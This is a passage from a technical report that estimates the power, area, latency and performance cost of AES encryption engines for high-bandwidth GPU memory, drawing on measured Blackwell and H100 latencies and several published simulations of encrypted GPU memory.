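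Control circuits and key registers can use more power than the cipher itself. In the 7 nm design, they draw 32 mW, five times as much as the AES core. Enough copies of the whole processor to handle 8 TB/s would draw 136 W with a 256-bit key, compared with 18 W for the cores alone. A pipelined engine spreads this overhead over far more data. Giving each of 256 pipelined engines a full set of the 7 nm design's extra hardware would add about 11 W, and most of the key registers could have their clocks turned off because a memory key rarely changes.

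Counter mode can save a little energy on long reads. Neighbouring blocks have nearly the same address and often the same counter, so the inputs to consecutive AES runs may differ in a single byte. One changed byte affects four bytes after the first round and all 16 after the second. Most of the S-boxes in the first two stages would therefore not switch, which might save 12% of the S-box energy in a 14-stage pipeline. The AES pipelines use the same amount of energy whatever data the memory holds.

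### Tags and side-channel protection

Tags account for 10 W of the central estimate. The multiplier adds about 25% to the energy of a 256-bit pipeline, based on the 57.7 pJ per block that Lee and colleagues report for a single-cycle multiplier. One extra AES run for every eight blocks adds 12.5%.

The 65 nm chip by Banerjee and colleagues is a poor guide to the energy that tags would add in a pipeline that accepts a block every cycle. It uses 4.08 pJ per bit for AES alone and 11.88 pJ per bit for AES-GCM, nearly three times as much. But its slow multiplier also makes AES-GCM take nearly three times as long per block, and the chip uses 47.5 pJ per cycle in both cases. The extra energy therefore probably comes largely from leakage and other constant power.

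Fetching tags and other security metadata also uses memory energy. In simulations by Xuan and colleagues of a TPU-like accelerator with DDR4, a scheme modelled on Intel's SGX raised memory energy by 30.8% compared with no protection. A scheme that stores only tags raised it by 13.8% with one tag per 64 bytes, and by 8.9% with one per 512 bytes. When the reference GPU is already moving 8 TB/s, metadata takes the place of useful data rather than raising memory power, so the GPU does less work for the same 224 W.

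Side-channel protection could use more power than tags do. If energy rises in proportion to area, the masking by Kumar and colleagues would add 19 W to the AES part of the central estimate, bringing the total to 56 W. Conventional masking would bring it to at least 66 W. Masked engines also need a constant supply of random bits, and generating them takes power too.

Nannipieri and colleagues use a countermeasure that needs less hardware. Their processor skips clock cycles at random, so that an attacker can't easily line up one power measurement with another. They describe the added hardware as negligible but say that the protection is incomplete. Skipping cycles also suits a memory engine badly, because with one engine per pseudo-channel at 1.95 GHz, every skipped cycle at peak traffic delays a block. The GPU would need a faster engine clock or more engines to compensate.

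### Watts taken from computation

A GPU at its power limit lowers its core clock to stay within that limit. If the 1,000 W limit covers both the processor dies and HBM, every watt used for encryption must be taken from the rest of the GPU, and the cores are the easiest part to slow down.

Suppose that 600 W of the limit goes to circuits that follow the core clock, with the rest going to HBM, leakage and the links to other chips. Near the top of its range, a GPU needs a higher voltage for a higher clock. If voltage rises in proportion to the clock, power rises with the cube of the clock, so giving up 37 W costs

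$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{37}{600}\right)^{1/3} \approx 2.1\%$$

of the clock speed. If the voltage is already at its minimum, power falls only in proportion to the clock and the loss is about 6%. NVIDIA doesn't publish how the B200 divides its power, so both the 600 W and the cube law are assumptions.

| Case | Power | Clock loss, voltage falls too | Clock loss, fixed voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 W | 0.4% | 1% |
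| Central | 37 W | 2.1% | 6% |
| Central with Kumar and colleagues' masking | 56 W | 3.2% | 9% |
| High | 98 W | 5.8% | 16% |

The loss in actual work is usually smaller. While a model generates text, the cores spend much of their time waiting for memory, so a 2% slower clock may not delay generation. Processing a long prompt keeps the cores busier, but the GPU reuses each weight for many tokens and reads memory less. At a quarter of peak traffic, the engines draw 9 W, which lowers the clock by about 0.5% under the cube law. The full 2.1% applies only when the GPU is at its power limit and saturating its memory bandwidth at the same time, which can happen on servers that mix prompt processing and text generation.

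An operator with spare power and cooling could raise the limit instead. An extra 37 W around the clock uses about 320 kWh a year, which costs $32 per GPU at 10 cents per kWh, excluding cooling.

The heat would be concentrated, though. In the central case, the engines would draw 37 W in 4 mm², or 9 W per mm². That is about 15 times the average for the two dies, even if they used the entire 1,000 W. *SEALing Neural Network Models* cites power and its effect on cooling as one reason memory controllers generally have just one encryption engine. A strip 40 micrometres deep is narrow enough for much of its heat to spread sideways into the surrounding silicon. But it would sit close to the HBM stacks, and memory cells lose charge faster when hot. Spacing the engines out, or moving the AES pipelines further into the die, which counter mode allows, would reduce the problem.

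## Latency added to a memory read

A read from HBM takes roughly 300 to 490 ns on an otherwise idle Blackwell GPU. Counter mode would usually add about half a nanosecond, and direct encryption about 7 to 15 ns. Counter mode adds less because only it can run AES while the memory is still responding. Adding engines doesn't shorten either delay, since every block still has to go through all the rounds of one engine.

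### Delay through the pipeline

The time a block spends in a pipelined engine is

$$t = \frac{r \times s}{f}$$

where $r$ is the number of rounds, $s$ is the number of pipeline stages per round and $f$ is the clock frequency. At 2 GHz with one stage per round, a block takes 5 ns with a 128-bit key and 7 ns with a 256-bit key. If the designer splits each round into two stages and keeps the clock at 2 GHz, the delays double to 10 and 14 ns.

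One stage per round is realistic at this clock, since the 7 nm core by Nannipieri and colleagues does a full round per cycle at 2.55 GHz. At that speed, 14 rounds take 5.5 ns. Moving the pipeline registers can't shorten this much, because the signal passes through the same logic wherever they are.

Synopsys sells an AES-XTS core with a latency "as low as 4 cycles" and lets customers choose the number of rounds per cycle. To finish ten rounds in four cycles, the core must do at least three rounds in at least one cycle, which requires a slower clock. Customers choose the throughput separately, from 128 to 4,096 bits per cycle. Sixteen of the widest cores at 1 GHz would cover the reference GPU's bandwidth.

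*Counter-light Memory Encryption* (Wang, Kotra and colleagues, 2024) reports that turning on direct encryption with a 128-bit key on an Intel server CPU made each memory read take 10 ns longer, twice the 5 ns calculated above. This measurement covers everything that encryption adds to a read, which may include extra pipeline stages and transfers between clock domains. The paper scales it by the number of AES rounds to estimate 14 ns for a 256-bit key. It is therefore safer to treat 7 ns as a good result for the GPU and 14 ns as a cautious one.

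### Three read timelines

The timelines below start when a read request reaches the memory controller. *TileLens* (2026), a proposal for memory systems that transfer data in large pieces, puts HBM's own read latency at about 100 ns. The other assumptions are a 256-bit key, a 7 ns AES pipeline, 2 ns to look up a counter in an on-chip cache and one 0.5 ns cycle for the XORs.

When the counter is on the chip, the controller looks it up while sending the read command to HBM. AES starts at 2 ns and the pad is ready at 9 ns, but the data doesn't arrive until 100 ns, so only the XOR adds latency to the read. Even a pipeline with two stages per round would finish more than 80 ns before the data arrives.

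When the counter is in memory, the lookup fails at 2 ns, and the controller sends a second read to HBM for the counter. The data arrives at 100 ns and waits for AES, which starts when the counter arrives at 102 ns and finishes at 109 ns. The plaintext is ready at 109.5 ns.

With direct encryption, the controller can calculate the address-dependent value $T$ while the memory responds, but it can't start the main AES run until 100 ns. The plaintext is ready at 107.5 ns. The two blocks of a 32-byte access enter the pipeline in consecutive cycles as they arrive, so decrypting both takes only one cycle longer than decrypting one.

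| | Counter on the chip | Counter in memory | Direct encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter available | 2 ns | 102 ns | – |
| Data arrives | 100 ns | 100 ns | 100 ns |
| AES starts | 2 ns | 102 ns | 100 ns |
| AES finishes | 9 ns | 109 ns | 107 ns |
| Plaintext ready | 100.5 ns | 109.5 ns | 107.5 ns |
| **Added latency** | **0.5 ns** | **9.5 ns** | **7.5 ns** |
| **Added, two stages per round** | **0.5 ns** | **16.5 ns** | **14.5 ns** |

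The middle column is optimistic because it assumes that the counter's read is as fast as the data's. Each bank of a memory chip keeps one row open, and reading from a different row means closing the old row and opening the new one. This takes 27.5 ns with the memory timings that Wang, Kotra and colleagues use in their simulations. If the data is in an open row and the counter isn't, the counter arrives about 30 ns after the data and the total added latency is 37 ns. On a busy GPU, the counter's request could also spend longer in a queue.

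How often a counter is missing from the chip depends on the access pattern. The counters for 180 GB of memory are too large to keep on the chip, since they take up 0.8% of memory, or about 1.4 GB, even in the compact format that Wang, Kotra and colleagues use. One 64-byte block of counters covers 8 KB of data, so a long sequential read needs a new block only every 8 KB, and the controller can fetch it in advance. For scattered reads over a large area, the counter would be missing most of the time.

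Authentication tags can add a few nanoseconds to any of these reads. If one tag covers 128 bytes, the controller needs all 128 to finish the check, and they take 4.1 ns to arrive over a pseudo-channel. The first 32 bytes arrive after 1 ns, so holding them until the check is complete delays them by at least 3 ns. A GPU could start using the data before the check finishes, but it would need a way to stop the results from leaving the chip if the check fails.

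### Buffers for pads that are ready early

When the counter is on the chip, the pad is ready about 90 ns before the data and has to be stored somewhere. The amount of storage is

$$\text{bytes waiting} = \text{bandwidth} \times \text{waiting time}$$

At 8 TB/s, holding pads for 100 ns takes 800 KB of buffer space, or 3.1 KB per pseudo-channel. *Tessera*'s 4 KB buffer would hold pads for 131 ns at this rate, and the area estimate already includes a buffer of that size for every pseudo-channel.

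Requests can wait in the controller's queue for much longer than 100 ns when the memory is busy. If AES starts as soon as a request enters the queue and the data arrives 500 ns later, storing the pads takes 4 MB. A better design keeps a 4-byte counter in the queue for each 32-byte access and starts AES later, which takes an eighth of the space.

The controller can time pad generation precisely because it schedules each memory command. The data follows the read command after a fixed delay, which is 13.75 ns in the simulations by Wang, Kotra and colleagues. With a similar delay in HBM, a 7 ns pipeline could start about 6 ns after the read command. If the pads were ready 1 or 2 ns early as a margin, they would take up only 8 to 16 KB across the GPU, or two to four pads per pseudo-channel. A 14 ns pipeline would have to start just before the read command, which is also possible because the controller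 selects each read before issuing it.

Data that arrives before its pad also needs a buffer. In the timeline with the counter in memory, if every read missed its counter, a 9.5 ns wait would require a 76 KB buffer, and a 37 ns wait would require about 300 KB.

### Measured latency on H100 and Blackwell GPUs

Researchers measure memory latency with a pointer chase, a program in which each read supplies the address of the next. The GPU can't overlap the reads, so the time per read is the full latency. Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026) used this method in *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* and measured 353 ns for a read from HBM and 145 ns for one from the L2, the GPU's last-level cache.

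Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same kind of test on the B300, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chip. A read took 295 ns when the core and the memory were on the same die and 489 ns when they were on different dies. With the GPU's default setting, which spreads data over both dies, a read took 466 ns.

| GPU and location of the data | L2 read | HBM read | Increase from 7.5 ns of direct encryption |
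|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 145 ns | 353 ns | 2.1% |
| B300, same die | 136 ns | 295 ns | 2.5% |
| B300, other die | 139 ns | 489 ns | 1.5% |
| B300, default layout | 137 ns | 466 ns | 1.6% |

Most of a memory read's latency comes from outside the HBM. A read that hits in the L2 takes around 140 ns, mainly to cross the chip and look up data in the caches. On the B300, going to memory attached to the same die adds another 159 ns, which is ample time for an AES pipeline to run during the access.

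Other measurements roughly agree. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports 659 clock cycles on the PCIe version of the H100, which is 375 ns at that card's maximum clock of 1.755 GHz. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* finds modestly higher memory latency on the B200 than on the H100. This fits the B300's result for the default layout, but not for memory on the same die.

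A slower pipeline that adds 14.5 ns would increase read latency by 3% to 5%. Reading from the other die on a B300 adds 193 ns, about 26 times as much as direct encryption would with the faster pipeline. NVIDIA accepted that delay to make a bigger GPU, so a few extra nanoseconds are unlikely to rule out encryption.

### How GPUs tolerate latency

A GPU core, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor, keeps dozens of groups of 32 threads ready to run. When one group is waiting for memory, the core switches to another that has its data. As long as enough reads are under way at once, the memory stays busy and the time each read takes hardly affects throughput.

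The formula for pad buffers also gives the amount of data that must be in flight. At 8 TB/s and 466 ns, that amount is 3.73 MB, or about 25 KB for each of the B200's 148 cores. Direct encryption raises the total to 3.79 MB. If every thread reads 16 bytes at a time, a group of 32 threads requests 512 bytes, so 25 KB requires about 50 groups with one read each, or 25 groups with two.

A program that already has more than 3.79 MB in flight wouldn't slow down. One that always has less would lose bandwidth in proportion to the added latency, or 1.6% with the default layout. Even a pure pointer chase on one die of a B300 would be only 2.5% slower, or 5% with the slower pipeline.

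Programmers can't always compensate for the added latency by requesting more data at once. Manjunath and Ramachandra M reached 91% of the H100's peak bandwidth with two reads in a row per thread, but eight reads per thread lowered the bandwidth by about 35%. They ruled out differences in total work and test order as causes, but did not find the actual cause.

GPU hardware can absorb only a limited amount of latency. *SlipStream* (Saxena, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) simulated a GPU that reads model weights from flash memory with HBM's bandwidth but a latency of 20 microseconds. Without special hardware for fetching data in advance, language models ran 10.8 times slower on average. According to the paper, current GPUs are built for a latency of about 1 microsecond, which is presumably the latency when the memory is busy. Encryption adds 7.5 ns, less than 1% of that.

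### Workloads that tolerate latency least

Extra latency slows a program most when each read depends on the one before it, when few threads are running, or when most reads miss the caches. Searching a large graph can involve all three conditions.

*Efficient Intra-Rack Resource Disaggregation for HPC Using Co-Packaged DWDM Photonics* (2023) describes a simulation of an A100, the H100's predecessor, with 25 to 35 ns added between the last-level cache and HBM. The 24 test programs slowed down by 5.35% on average, and those with the most cache misses generally slowed down the most. If the slowdown is proportional to the delay, adding 7.5 ns would slow the programs down by 1% to 2% on average.

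That simulation probably exaggerates the effect. In it, GPU programs ran 61% faster with 35 ns of added latency than with 85 ns. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that an A100 read takes 566 cycles, which is about 400 ns at the chip's maximum clock. Going from 35 to 85 ns of added latency would then lengthen each read by only 11 or 12%, which can't explain a 61% difference in speed.

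Language models tolerate added read latency better than many workloads. Saxena and colleagues found that the programs that multiply by the weights request them in the same order for every token, so software can start reads well before it needs the data. Latency is hardest to hide when a fast GPU serves a single user, because the GPU has little other work to do while it waits.

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) found that an H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth in this case. Much of the lost time came from the CPU launching many small GPU programs one by one. Replaying them as a single recorded sequence made generation 1.26 times faster.

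Each of these small programs starts with no other work in progress, so it waits the full memory latency for its first reads. If a token requires 300 programs and each begins with three reads that must run one after another, direct encryption would add about 7 microseconds per token. A token took nearly 15 milliseconds in Chen's test of a 7-billion-parameter model, so the slowdown would be about 0.05%.

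### Counter-light encryption

Latency matters more on CPUs than on GPUs because CPUs have far fewer threads to switch between. Wang, Kotra and colleagues measured how much direct encryption slows CPUs and proposed a way to avoid most of the slowdown.

The 10 ns increase comes from a pointer chase that isolated the latency of AES on the Intel CPU. The chase covered 128 MB, much more than the 24 MB cache could hold. It ran with the clock fixed at 2.4 GHz and prefetching turned off, because prefetching would have loaded data before the program requested it.

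They then ran 12 programs with irregular memory access, most of them graph algorithms such as PageRank and breadth-first search. With direct encryption on, these programs ran 9% slower on average. In a simulation of a 256-bit key, with 14 ns of added latency, the slowdown was 13%.

Ordinary counter mode wasn't a good alternative for these programs. In simulation, the counter arrived after the data in 22% of all cache misses, usually by less than 5 ns but sometimes by more than 35 ns. Fetching the counters for reads slowed the programs by 7% on average, not counting the extra traffic for writes and for the tree that protects the counters.

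Counter-light encryption makes the counter arrive with the data. Server memory stores 16 bytes of error-correction data with every 64 bytes. In an earlier design that Wang, Kotra and colleagues build on, 8 of these bytes hold an authentication tag and the other 8 hold a parity value, the XOR of the tag and the eight 8-byte pieces of data. They add the counter to the parity:

$$\text{parity} = \text{counter} \oplus D_1 \oplus D_2 \oplus \dots \oplus D_8 \oplus \text{tag}$$

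When the block arrives, the controller recovers the counter by XORing the parity with the data and the tag. The counter therefore takes up no extra space and needs no second read.

This alone wouldn't save any time, because AES would still start only after the data arrived. The design therefore makes the pad from two AES results, one for the address and one for the counter. The hardware calculates the first while the memory responds. For the second, it keeps a 4 KB table of 128 results for common counter values. Many blocks can share a counter value because their addresses differ. When the controller writes a block, it picks a value from the table where possible. In earlier work with the same kind of table, the table held the counter for over 90% of reads.

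Looking up the stored result and combining it with the one for the address takes 2 ns. The controller can recover the counter 1.25 ns before the whole block has arrived, so the pad is ready 0.75 ns after the block arrives.

Writes still update the counters and the tree, which uses bandwidth. If memory traffic exceeds 60% of the maximum during a 100-microsecond period, the controller uses direct encryption for writes in the next period. A reserved counter value marks those blocks so that the controller can later decrypt them with the right method.

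In simulation, Counter-light ran the irregular programs at most 2% slower on average than without encryption, and the worst of them 5% slower. It slowed programs with regular access patterns by 0.5%, compared with 3.4% under direct encryption. With a quarter of the normal bandwidth, Counter-light was at most 1.4% slower than direct encryption, but without switching modes it was 20% slower on average.

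The new way of making pads is less certain to be secure than AES itself. Wang, Kotra and colleagues gave the equations for the simplest attack to an automated solver, which found no solution in more than two months. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the design would withstand an attack by a state laboratory. Like direct encryption, the design is also vulnerable to an attacker who restores an old block together with its tag.

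A GPU would gain less from Counter-light than a CPU would. During text generation, memory traffic would often be above the 60% threshold, so most new data would use direct encryption anyway. HBM3 also has only 4 bytes of check bits per 64 bytes of data, too few for an 8-byte tag and an 8-byte parity value. Model weights don't change while the model runs, so the GPU can avoid late counters for them more simply, by keeping one counter for all the weights in a register and changing it whenever it loads new ones.

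## Whether the engines limit GPU performance in simulation

If the AES engines' combined throughput is below the memory bandwidth, a program that needs the full bandwidth slows down in proportion. Of two groups that simulated GPUs with encrypted memory, one found that the engines were the bottleneck and proposed leaving half the weights in most neural network layers unencrypted. The other found that the number of engines hardly mattered, because most of the slowdown came from reading and writing security metadata.

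### Six engines at 8 GB/s

In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues simulated NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 480, a 2010 graphics card with 15 cores and six memory controllers. They gave each controller one 8 GB/s AES engine, for a total of 48 GB/s. The card's memory delivers up to 177 GB/s over 384 data wires at 3.7 Gb/s each, so the engines could keep up with only 27% of peak traffic.

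Encryption cut the instructions the GPU completed per cycle by 45% to 54% for matrix multiplication and by 30% to 38% for three image-recognition networks, whose inference took 39% to 60% longer. Counter mode performed worse than direct encryption unless the on-chip cache for counters was enlarged to 1.5 MB, twice the size of the GPU's last-level cache.

These losses would be larger for a program that reads memory as fast as it can. Such a program would lose 73% of its speed if its bandwidth fell from 177 to 48 GB/s, and text generation with a language model would probably lose almost as much.

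### Encrypting half of the weights

Zuo and colleagues responded with SEAL, a design that encrypts less data. SEAL treats a layer's weights as a matrix in which each row multiplies one channel of the layer's input. It adds up the absolute values of the weights in each row and encrypts the half of the rows with the largest sums. It also has to encrypt the input channels that those rows multiply, because a layer computes $Y = X\omega$, where $X$ is the input and $\omega$ the weights, and an attacker who saw all of $X$ and $Y$ could solve for $\omega$. SEAL fully encrypts a few layers near the input and output.

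SEAL also uses an extra memory chip to store each 8-byte counter beside its 128 bytes of data, so the GPU doesn't need a second read to fetch the counter. With both changes, the networks ran 5% to 7% slower than without encryption.

SEAL leaves half the weights in most layers unencrypted on the memory bus, along with the matching channels of intermediate data. Zuo and colleagues tested how much this helps an attacker copy the network, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker had 5,000 pictures, generated 40,000 more and used the victim's network to label them, then kept the exposed weights and retrained the rest. A complete copy of the network classified about 94% of test pictures correctly, compared with 75% for a network retrained without any stolen weights. When SEAL encrypted at least 40% of the weights, the exposed ones gave the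 attacker almost no advantage over having none.

This is weak evidence for a large language model, because the test measures how well a retrained copy works when the thief has little data, and a state laboratory could have far more data and computing power. Encrypting half of the HBM also doesn't help much with the draft SL5 standard, because the HBM would still need tamper protection.

### Why 8 GB/s is too low

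The 8 GB/s figure comes from five published engines that process between 1.5 and 19 GB/s. It is their median, although Zuo and colleagues call it an average (the mean is 10.2 GB/s). They list one of the five, Intel's 45 nm accelerator, at 1.1 mm², but other papers give 0.15 mm². Intel measured the accelerator at 1.1 volts, so the 1.1 mm² might be the voltage copied by mistake.

An engine that processes 8 GB/s accepts 500 million 16-byte blocks a second. A pipelined engine that accepts one block per cycle reaches that rate at 500 MHz, and Intel's accelerator ran at 2.1 GHz in 2011. If the six simulated engines had accepted one block per cycle at 1.85 GHz, the clock of the simulated memory, they would have kept up with the memory's full 177 GB/s.

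A designer could also use more than one engine per controller. Zuo and colleagues took the figure of one from earlier CPU designs, where a memory channel carries roughly 6 to 26 GB/s and one engine is often about enough. They argue that more engines would be "ruinously costly" because memory controllers get less than 10% of a die that is usually 90 to 600 mm². But four 8 GB/s engines per controller would have been enough for the GTX 480. Even at 1 mm² each, those 24 engines would occupy 4% of a 600 mm² die, which is a significant area but a smaller sacrifice than a third of the GPU's performance. With Intel's 0.15 mm² accelerator, the same bandwidth would need 27 engines and about 4 mm².

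Using one AES engine per memory controller makes even less sense at 8 TB/s. With 16 controllers and 8 GB/s per engine, the reference GPU's engines would process 128 GB/s in total, or 1.6% of the memory bandwidth.

### A GPU with enough engines

Yuan and colleagues simulated an 80-core Volta GPU with 64 pipelined AES engines, enough for its full memory bandwidth of 868 GB/s. They ran 14 programs, including graph search, clustering, fluid dynamics and the training of a small neural network.

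With counter mode, authentication tags and a tree to protect the counters, the programs ran 65.9% slower on average. The worst case, a fluid simulation called lbm, was 91% slower. Each source of delay was then removed in turn to find the cause. Making AES and the tag calculation instantaneous didn't help, but giving the GPU metadata caches that never miss brought it close to its unprotected speed.

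On average, tags made up 26% of all memory requests and counters 22%, and tree nodes and updates added more. This metadata traffic slows a program noticeably only when the memory is busy. Three programs that used less than 2% of the bandwidth barely slowed down, although metadata made up 63% to 75% of their traffic.

Yuan and colleagues then compared direct encryption and counter mode with different amounts of protection against tampering:

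| Protection | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Direct encryption, 40 cycles of latency | 1.3% |
| Direct encryption, 160 cycles of latency | 5.9% |
| Counter mode | 33.1% |
| Counter mode with a tree for the counters | 43.9% |
| Direct encryption with tags | 42.7% |
| Counter mode with tags and a tree | 63.5% |
| Direct encryption with tags and a tree | 71.9% |

The slowdown for the full counter-mode scheme is a little lower here than the 65.9% above, probably because the caches in this comparison could merge repeated requests for the same metadata.

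Direct encryption slows the GPU little because it stores no extra data. The 1.3% slowdown is a conservative estimate for a modern GPU because the simulation used a longer delay. Its 40 cycles equal 35 to 47 ns, depending on which of the simulated GPU's clocks they refer to, compared with an estimated 7 to 15 ns for the reference GPU. At a delay of 160 cycles, three programs slowed by more than 10%. One of them had too few threads to hide the delay, and another missed the last-level cache on 97% of its accesses.

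Counter mode's 33% slowdown comes from fetching and updating the counters, and doesn't include protecting them against tampering. An attacker who restores an old counter can make the GPU use the same pad twice, so a secure version also needs the tree, which raises the slowdown to 43.9%. If one counter covers all the model weights and stays in an on-chip register, the GPU can read the weights without fetching counters from memory or checking them against the tree.

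Yuan and colleagues also disagree with SEAL about area. They estimate 0.0036 mm² per engine in a 12 nm process, or 0.23 mm² for all 64. This is probably too low, because they scaled it from a 14 nm engine of 0.0049 mm², which has room for only about 46,000 gates at the density of Intel's 14 nm process. The smallest pipelined engine described earlier has 78,800 gates. But even 64 engines of 200,000 gates each would take up only about 2 mm² of the real Volta chip's 815 mm², at that chip's average density.

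### Why the two results differ

A simple model accounts for most of the disagreement. The rate at which a program can move data is

$$R = \min\left(D,\; E,\; \frac{B}{1+m}\right)$$

where $D$ is the rate the program would reach without encryption, $E$ is the combined throughput of the engines, $B$ is the memory bandwidth, and $m$ is the number of bytes of metadata moved for each byte of data. The smallest of the three terms sets the speed.

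| | SEAL's comparison GPU | Simulated Volta GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, $B$ | 177 GB/s | 868 GB/s |
| Engine throughput, $E$ | 48 GB/s | 868 GB/s |
| Metadata per byte of data, $m$ | About 0.33 | About 1 |
| Limit from metadata, $B/(1+m)$ | 133 GB/s | 434 GB/s |
| Lowest limit | Engines | Metadata |

The values of $m$ are rough because they come from counts of memory requests and treat all requests as the same size. The left column is for ordinary counter mode, before SEAL's changes. It explains why fetching counters slowed the GPU only slightly in that simulation compared with direct encryption, even though it added 31% to 35% to memory accesses. The engines limited throughput, so the memory had bandwidth to spare.

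The model also explains why most programs ran at the same speed when Yuan and colleagues removed half of their engines. The remaining 32 could process 435 GB/s, almost exactly the bandwidth left for data after metadata transfers. Some programs ran slightly faster because delaying some requests changed the order in which the GPU ran its threads.

They conclude that one pipelined engine per controller is a reasonable solution, but note that AES throughput may become a limit once the metadata problem is solved. This caveat is important for encrypted model weights because $m$ is zero with direct encryption and no tags. Their most demanding program uses 83% of the bandwidth, or 720 GB/s, and 32 engines would slow it by about 40%.

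### Reducing metadata traffic

Much of the metadata traffic was avoidable. *PSSM* (Yuan, Solihin and Zhou, 2021) simulated the same GPU and traced part of this traffic to how the GPU spreads addresses over its memory controllers. One block of counters covered 16 KB of neighbouring addresses, but the GPU spread those addresses over its 32 controllers in 256-byte pieces. Many controllers therefore fetched a copy of the same counter block and used only a small part of it.

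Their solution numbers the data by its position within each controller's memory. Each counter block then covers only one controller's data, so no other controller needs a copy. They also rearranged the counters so that a controller could fetch them in smaller pieces. For encryption without tamper protection, the average slowdown fell from 29.53% to 5.18%.

With tags and a tree, it fell from 59.22% to 16.84%. The size of the tags and the amount of data each one covered had a large effect:

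| Design | Tag | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 bytes per 32 bytes of data | 59.2% |
| PSSM | 8 bytes per 32 bytes | 42.0% |
| PSSM | 4 bytes per 32 bytes | 31.1% |
| PSSM | 8 bytes per 128 bytes | 19.1% |
| PSSM | 4 bytes per 128 bytes | 16.8% |

The headline figure of 16.84% therefore depends on a 4-byte tag, which a random forgery passes once in about 4.3 billion attempts. A full 8-byte tag adds only about two percentage points, which seems worthwhile against a capable attacker. Tags remained the largest source of overhead even in the best design.

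These results are less informative about how many engines a GPU needs. Yuan, Solihin and Zhou used one pipelined engine per controller. If each engine processed 13.6 GB/s, as in the earlier study, the engines alone should have slowed the 16 programs by about 10% on average, based on the bandwidth each program uses without encryption. The reported slowdown is 5.18%, about half that, even though it includes the effect of counter traffic. The simulated engines may have run at the GPU's core clock of 1,132 MHz, which would reduce the expected slowdown to about 3%. Either way, the average doesn't show the effect on the few programs that use most of the available bandwidth, which are the ones that most resemble text generation.

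Other simulated designs reduced the metadata further. Na, Lee and colleagues (2021) observed in *Common Counters* that GPU programs write much of their memory only once, when the CPU first sends the data. Large regions can therefore share one counter, which cut the slowdown in their tests to 2.9%. In *Plutus*, Abdullah, Zhou and Awad (2023) replaced counter mode with AES-XTS, which can't start decrypting until the data arrives but let them check much of the data without fetching tags. Together with smaller counters and tree blocks, this saved enough bandwidth to outweigh the longer wait for AES, and their GPU ran 16.86% faster on average than one using PSSM.

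*Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs* (Yuan, 2023), a dissertation that continues the same work, contains the closest match to reading model weights. Its design detects data that the GPU only reads and data that it reads in long runs. All read-only data shares one counter on the chip, and long runs need only one 8-byte tag per 4 KB. In one program, more than 99% of memory accesses were both read-only and part of long runs, and metadata added only 0.78% to the program's traffic.

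With so little metadata, the engines again become the bottleneck unless their throughput matches the memory bandwidth. If a language model would otherwise use 82% of the reference GPU's peak bandwidth, or 6.6 TB/s, having only half the engines, enough for 4 TB/s, would make text generation 39% slower. A GPU that reads encrypted weights therefore needs the full set of engines, even though the simulated Volta GPU appeared to need only half.

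### What the simulations can't show at 8 TB/s

No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to model AES engines on a GPU with several terabytes per second of HBM bandwidth. Yang and Jog (2026) simulated a GPU with confidential computing but unencrypted HBM, so their results concern data moving between the CPU and GPU. *SeDA* (2025) and the 2026 simulations by Xuan and colleagues cover encrypted memory for specialised AI accelerators. They support the finding about metadata, since protecting data in units of 512 bytes instead of 64 greatly reduced memory traffic. But the accelerators Xuan and colleagues simulated have only 10 and 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

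*CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding how a model is laid out in GPU memory, asserts without a simulation that encrypting HBM would impose "prohibitive overhead" on every access. The simulations of direct encryption give little support for this claim if the GPU has enough engines and doesn't need tags, but they are for much older hardware.

The whole simulated Volta GPU has less memory bandwidth than one of the reference GPU's eight HBM stacks. The reference GPU also has five times as much bandwidth per core, 54 GB/s compared with 11 GB/s. Each of its cores has to keep more reads in flight to use that bandwidth, so its tolerance of latency may differ somewhat from the Volta GPU's. The estimates from measured Blackwell latencies are better evidence of the reference GPU's tolerance.

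The simulations also protect only 4 GB of memory. Covering 180 GB with the same counter and tree design would take 45 times as many counters and about one more level in the tree. Checking a counter that isn't in the cache could then take an extra memory read. The larger memory makes no difference for weights that share a counter stored on the chip.

None of the simulated programs runs a language model. SEAL's networks classify images, and most of the programs on the Volta GPU are scientific or graph workloads. Some of them, such as lbm, put much more pressure on the metadata caches than streaming through model weights would. Yuan and colleagues simulated each program for 4 million cycles, or about 3.5 milliseconds of GPU time. That is less than a quarter of the time an H100 took to produce one token in Chen's test of a 7-billion-parameter model. For a language model, the average slowdowns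 therefore probably overstate the effect of metadata and understate the effect of having too few engines.

The simulations also leave out power. The simulated GPUs run at fixed clock speeds, so adding engines never reduces the power available to the cores. Yuan estimated that the design that detects read-only data uses 6.09% more energy per instruction than no protection, but that estimate excludes the AES engines and the hardware that computes tags.

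*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes an order-of-magnitude estimate of the work involved, using 75 operations per byte for AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. At 3,000 GB/s, about the H100's memory bandwidth, that would be 11% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate. It doesn't imply 11% of the chip's power, because dedicated AES circuits need much less energy than general-purpose cores for the same work. On the reference GPU, the central estimate of 37 W would lower the core clock by about 2% at the power limit. That is more than the 1.3% that Yuan and colleagues found for the latency of direct encryption, and none of these simulations would show the lower clock.

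## Server CPUs and GPUs that already encrypt their memory

Intel has built AES engines into its processors' memory controllers since 2015, and AMD since 2017. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPU encrypts about 1.6 TB/s of traffic to its external memory, a fifth of the reference GPU's bandwidth. The three companies publish very little about the area and power of their engines, but their products provide evidence about speed, latency and what the makers left out to reduce overhead.

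### Intel's SGX engine

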